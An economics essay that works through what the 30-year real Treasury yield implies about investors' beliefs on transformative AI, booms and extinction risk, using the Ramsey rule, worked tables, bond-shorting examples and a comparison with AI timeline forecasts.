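In January 2023, with the 30-year real yield at 1.6%, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the bond market had badly mispriced it. The yield has since roughly doubled. To judge what the current yield implies, we need to know how high it would be if investors expected transformative AI, and that depends heavily on how sure they were that it was coming.

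### When a boom is only probable

Suppose again that ρ = 1%, σ = 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, so a 30-year loan repaid in one sum yields 3%. If everyone knew that growth would jump to 30% for the last ten years of the loan, the Ramsey rule would give a yield of 12.3%. Now suppose investors think this boom has only a 10% chance.

The correct yield in this model is only about 3.33%. Putting expected growth into the Ramsey rule gives too high a figure. Growth over the thirty years averages 11.3% a year with the boom and 2% without it, so expected growth is 2.9% and the rule gives 3.9%.

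The shortcut goes wrong because the bond is worth very little to people in the rich future. They would pay about $41 today for a promise of $100 if they knew there would be no boom, and about $3.60 if they knew there would be one. With a 10% chance of the boom, they pay

0.9 × $41 + 0.1 × $3.60 = about $37

Only 36 cents of this comes from the boom. The chance of a boom lowers the price by about 9%, which adds only a third of a percentage point to the yield when spread over thirty years.

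A bigger boom could not do much more, because the bond can't be worth less than nothing. If it has a probability p of becoming worthless, buyers will pay 1 − p times the usual price. The yield then rises by

−ln(1 − p) / 30

This is the most that a chance p of any boom can add to the yield. It is 0.35 percentage points if p is 10% and 2.3 points if p is 50%. The same formula gives the exact effect of extinction risk, where p is the chance that humanity dies out before the bond matures.

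The table shows how many percentage points different beliefs add to the 30-year yield. Both booms last for the final ten years. The last column shows the incorrect result of putting average growth into the Ramsey rule.

| Probability | Boom with 10% growth | Boom with 30% growth | Extinction | Mistaken answer for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
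| 20% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 1.87 |
| 50% | 1.07 | 2.11 | 2.31 | 4.67 |
| 90% | 2.28 | 6.22 | 7.68 | 8.40 |

Uncertainty about σ matters much less when the boom is only a possibility than when it is certain. The Ramsey rule divides growth by σ, so a certain boom with 30% growth adds 4.7 points to the yield if σ = 2 and 18.7 points if σ = 0.5. A 10% chance of the same boom adds 0.26 points if σ = 2 and 0.35 points if σ = 0.5. The quoted TIPS yield would respond a little less than the table shows, because TIPS pay interest before maturity. For example, a 10% chance that the bond becomes worthless after twenty years would raise the quoted yield by about 0.28 points.

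### The estimates from 2023

Chow and colleagues allowed for this kind of uncertainty in their original post. They took their probabilities from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast implied a little over a 60% chance of transformative AI within thirty years. They assumed a 15% chance that it would cause extinction and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30% a year. Their model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without AI. The split between extinction and growth made little difference to the rate, which was 5.8% if AI was certain to be safe and 6.3% if it was certain to be fatal.

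They estimated much larger effects for very short timelines. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would raise the 30-year rate by 13 percentage points, and a 50% chance by 2032 would raise it by 6.5. Since real rates had never exceeded 5% in their data, they wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" such short timelines.

These results are higher than the 2.3-point limit for a 50% chance because the model assumes that if AI has not arrived by 2027, it remains just as likely to arrive in each later year. The chance that it arrives within thirty years is therefore over 98%. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will transform the world by 2027, and that otherwise it never will, should expect the 30-year rate to rise by at most 2.3 points. The larger results therefore test the belief that AI is both near and almost inevitable.

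Smaller probabilities had modest effects in 2023 too. A 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 raised the 30-year rate by 1.1 percentage points, and a 10% chance raised it by 0.5.

### Working backwards from the yield

We can turn the formula around to estimate a probability from a yield, but we need to know what the yield would be without AI. Here is what a yield of 3.1%, roughly its level in late November 2026, implies for different answers:

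| Yield without AI | Implied chance of extinction within 30 years | Or implied chance of the late boom with 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 3% | 3% |
| 2.5% | 16% | 18% |
| 2.0% | 28% | 30% |
| 1.5% | 38% | 41% |

Nobody can observe the values in the first column. Model estimates of just one part of the TIPS yield, the short-term rates investors expect, differ by about a percentage point, which is enough to change the implied probability of extinction from 3% to 28%. The simple Ramsey model doesn't help, because in 2023 its prediction without any AI was already 1.2 points above the actual yield.

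Looking at changes in the yield avoids part of this problem. If AI had caused the whole rise of 0.6 percentage points between February and July 2026, and investors had ignored AI before then, they would now have to put the chance of a boom or extinction at 16% or more. But other causes can explain much or all of that rise.

Expectations of good and bad outcomes from AI can also offset each other in the yield. Suppose investors see a 10% chance of the late boom and a 10% chance that AI leaves them consuming half as much as they otherwise would. With σ = 1, the bond is worth twice as much to them in the second case. The two effects cancel almost exactly, so the yield stays at 3% even though investors see a 20% chance that AI will transform their lives. In the abstract of a 2026 paper on Marginal Revolution, Maresca likewise advises caution in using long-term yields to infer what markets expect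 from AI.

Halperin himself won't convert yields into probabilities. When the economists Benzell and Fradkin pressed him for numbers in *Basil Halperin*, an episode of their podcast, he told them, "I'm not here to make quantitative forecasts." The 30-year real yield was then 2.6%. He said a rise of another percentage point would surprise and interest him, and a risk-free real rate above 15% would mean transformative AI had arrived. In the model, a one-point rise requires at least a 26% chance of a boom or extinction. By early October 2026 the yield had risen about 0.8 points from the level he quoted, although almost all of the autumn rise came from rates for the next ten years.

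### Betting on higher yields

If the yield is too low, someone should be able to profit by correcting it. Suppose Anna runs a hedge fund and expects investors to start taking AI into account, which would push the 30-year real yield from 3% to 6%. She borrows a new 30-year TIPS with a 3% coupon and sells it for $100. If the yield jumps to 6% the next day, the bond's price falls by about 41%, so she buys it back for $59 and keeps the difference.

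Chow and colleagues suggested this kind of bet in 2023. They reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written that he was, or had been, betting against 30-year government bonds. They estimated that a fund holding long-term TIPS would lose 60% if yields rose by three percentage points. This estimate is too high, because they multiplied the rise by the fund's price sensitivity at the old yield, and prices become less sensitive as yields rise.

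Anna has to pay for the time she waits. Each year she owes the bond's lender the 3% interest, while the cash from the sale earns, say, 1% after inflation. If the yield stays at 3% until it jumps, her results per $100 of bonds are roughly as follows, before any fee for borrowing them:

| Years until the jump | Fall in the bond's price | Cost of waiting | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $41 | $0 | $41 |
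| 5 | $38 | $10 | $28 |
| 10 | $34 | $20 | $14 |
| 15 | $29 | $30 | −$1 |

Yields could also fall first. If a recession took the yield from 3% to 1%, the price of a new bond would rise to about $152, and Anna would lose $52. That is more than she would gain if the yield rose by three points. Her lenders would demand more collateral, and her own investors might withdraw their money before she turned out to be right.

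The bet has worked well since 2023. The price of a TIPS issued at 1.6% would have fallen by about a quarter by late November 2026. But most of the rise in yields probably had other causes, so the gain doesn't show that the reasoning behind the bet was correct. Buying shares paid much better, so people who believed in AI had little reason to bet against bonds instead.

Chow and colleagues estimated that if markets were wrong about AI, at least $1 trillion was at stake in US Treasury bonds alone. Private investors held $17 trillion of them, and a rise of three percentage points in all yields would have cut their value by about $2 trillion, slightly more than half of it from bonds with over ten years to maturity. But no trader could collect anything like $1 trillion, because selling on that scale would push yields up. By the formula above, yields would rise three points only if investors saw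 at least a 59% chance of a boom or extinction.

### Whether the winnings would be worth having

If Anna expects AI to kill everyone, she profits only if other investors become frightened early enough for her to enjoy the money. One commenter on the forum post *AGI and the EMH* objected that the trade is therefore a bet on when the world will notice AI, and that the time between that and AI's arrival might be very short.

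Chow and colleagues replied that the objection isn't specific to AI. Every trade depends on the market eventually agreeing with the trader, so the objection would rule out betting against any wrong price. This reply works better for growth than for extinction. The buyer of an undervalued share can hold it and collect the dividends, even if nobody else ever recognizes its value. A bet on fast growth similarly pays off once the growth arrives. In the model, Anna's cash then earns about 31% a year while she still pays 3% on the bond, although each dollar matters less to her by then. A bet on extinction doesn't pay off when extinction arrives, so traders have much less reason to correct a yield that doesn't reflect extinction risk than one that doesn't reflect growth.

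Borrowing to spend gets around this problem. In an example from Chow and colleagues, someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow at 0% should borrow $10 now, because she will have to repay it only if she survives. She would want to borrow more at any interest rate below 100%. They suggested that philanthropists who expect transformative AI soon should borrow to pay for work on AI safety.

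People who expect transformative AI could raise interest rates by borrowing and spending more now, before anyone else changes their mind, but only if enough of them do it. Few people can borrow large sums for thirty years at close to the government's rate without collateral, and even a billionaire's extra spending is tiny compared with the world's savings. Extinction risk would probably not affect the yield much unless a large share of savers believed in it.

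### How much bond investors know

One reason to trust the yield is that Treasury bonds are among the most heavily traded assets in the world, and anyone with better information about future interest rates can profit from it. Investors have almost certainly heard the arguments about AI, too. Chow and colleagues pointed out that the asset manager Cathie Wood had publicly predicted that AI could raise growth to 30–50% a year, and that Masayoshi Son of SoftBank had raised $100 billion on the basis that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. But both mainly invest in technology companies, so their beliefs affect share prices more directly than bond yields.

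To price AI into a 30-year bond, investors have to judge how a new technology will change the whole economy over decades, with little feedback on whether they are right. Markets have sometimes worked out surprising things, but in the following two cases investors were judging which company would gain or lose from something that had already happened. Share prices after the Challenger disaster seem to have reflected which company was responsible before any definitive information was public. Chow and colleagues also describe how the economist Armen Alchian used share prices in the 1950s to work out that American hydrogen bombs contained lithium.

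The fall in yields around the release of new AI models is more direct evidence. If Andrews and Farboodi are right that news about AI caused it, bond investors are at least paying attention to AI. But under the Ramsey rule, yields should rise on good news about growth, so the result makes it harder to translate a yield into a probability of transformative AI.

The most informed critic of *AGI and the EMH*, a hedge fund trader who specialises in interest rates, commented that nobody in these markets was talking about AI causing a massive increase in growth. According to the comment, traders rarely price in events more than one or two years ahead because too much can happen in the meantime, such as a war or a pandemic. The trader added that if speculators did push up long-term rates because they expected a distant boom, the higher rates would weaken the economy, and the Federal Reserve would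 cut rates and buy bonds until the speculators lost money.

Part of this is out of date, since investors now often talk about AI and bond yields, although mostly about borrowing by AI companies. The Federal Reserve's power is also limited, because holding rates down would cause inflation if people expected to be far richer and had already begun to spend more. But the point about short horizons is still strong. Another commenter noted that Jane Street, a trading firm whose staff include many people familiar with arguments about AI, doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates. An employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and persuade someone else to put up hundreds of millions of dollars.

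The yield also depends on whose beliefs set bond prices. Suppose prices reflect a wealth-weighted average of investors' beliefs, as Halperin again argued to Benzell and Fradkin. Then if investors with 5% of the wealth were certain of a boom or extinction and the rest gave it no chance, the average probability would be 5%, which would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the yield. A well-informed minority could therefore be right without noticeably raising the yield.

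Commenters on the post by Chow and colleagues disagreed about whether Covid showed that markets are slow to anticipate major events. Critics noted that US share prices began to crash only on 20 February 2020, although some forum users had been warning about a pandemic since late January. Others replied that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries besides China reported ten or more new cases, so investors had reacted as soon as they had clear evidence of international spread. Even if the critics are right, investors were only about a month late. A similar delay would hardly matter for AI that arrives in the 2040s, but investors might take longer to react to AI, because they had seen pandemics before and could count Covid cases every day.

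Fradkin also thought, on the podcast, that by the time enough investors expected growth of 30%, other signs would already be obvious, such as spending of 5% or 10% of GDP on data centres and energy. Halperin disagreed, because interest rates can rise as soon as people expect a boom, whereas data centres and energy infrastructure take time to build. Who is right depends on how far ahead bond investors look.

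### Comparing the yield with AI forecasts

The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Suppose bond investors put the chance at 50% and were sure that such AI would quickly cause either extinction or economic growth of 30% a year. The 30-year yield would then be at least 2.3 percentage points higher than without AI, even if investors saw no chance of AI reaching that level later.

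A ten-year loan is a better test of such early dates because the same risk is spread over fewer years. These beliefs would raise its yield by about six or seven percentage points. The ten-year real yield was about 2.9% in early December, so without AI it would have to be around −3% or −4%. It seems very unlikely that bond investors as a group hold these beliefs, unless they also see a large chance that AI will make them poorer.

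Investors could still agree with the AI Futures Project about the technology. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if AI progress was rapid, compared with 2.5% overall. If investors gave that outcome a 50% chance and expected the extra point of growth to last thirty years, the 30-year yield would rise by only about half a point. At the 14% chance the economists gave rapid progress, it would rise by about 0.1 points. The yield is therefore better evidence about the economic effects investors expect from AI than about when they expect powerful AI to arrive.

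Slower forecasts are also hard to reconcile with the yield if we assume that powerful AI must bring explosive growth or extinction. In two surveys cited in the 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues, the median machine learning researcher expected AI to outperform people at every task by around 2060. That implies nearly a 50% chance of this happening before a 30-year bond bought today matures, which could raise the bond's yield by up to about two percentage points.

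Halperin's own date is later than the AI Futures Project's. He told Benzell and Fradkin that he could arrive at a date in the late 2040s by extending the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, while allowing for slower growth in computing power and a need for greater reliability. He treats interest rates as a rough check on this kind of reasoning. In March 2026 he told the Mercatus Center that market prices do not imply a radical acceleration in the next five or ten years, or perhaps even twenty, but he still thought one was quite possible in the long run.

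### Forecasts of the 30-year real yield

Forecasts of the 30-year real yield that depend on whether powerful AI arrives are hard to find. Metaculus' question *What will be the value of "Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities"* attracted 34 forecasters, but it covered only the yield on 14 May 2026 and did not mention AI. Cowen predicted in 2024 that AI would raise real rates for a long time, without saying by how much.

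Models differ widely on how the prospect of transformative AI affects the 30-year real interest rate. In the 2023 model, the rate is 5.9% before AI arrives. In Maresca's 2025 model, it is between about 6% and 15% before arrival, and interest rates settle at around 35% once AI has arrived and growth has reached 30%. In his 2026 model, yields fall slightly.

Professional forecasters expect much smaller changes. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* reports that their median forecast of productivity growth over ten years rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026. The equilibrium real interest rate implied by their forecasts rose from about 1.0% to 1.7%. They began raising their productivity forecasts about a year after their first survey following ChatGPT's release, so they were either slow to notice AI or waiting for evidence that it affected the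 economy.

A market that paid out if growth passed some threshold would seem to be a more direct measure. Halperin complained to Benzell and Fradkin that he regularly looks for a good long-term one and finds none. The closest he knew of was a bet on the site Kalshi about whether AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030.

Even a perfect market in contracts on explosive growth would understate its probability, for the same reason that bonds do. Suppose a contract pays $100 in thirty years if the late boom happens, and everyone gives the boom a 10% chance. Traders who expect to be rich in that case would pay only about 36 cents for the contract, while a bond that is certain to pay $100 costs $37. Dividing the contract's price by the bond's would imply a probability of only about 1%.
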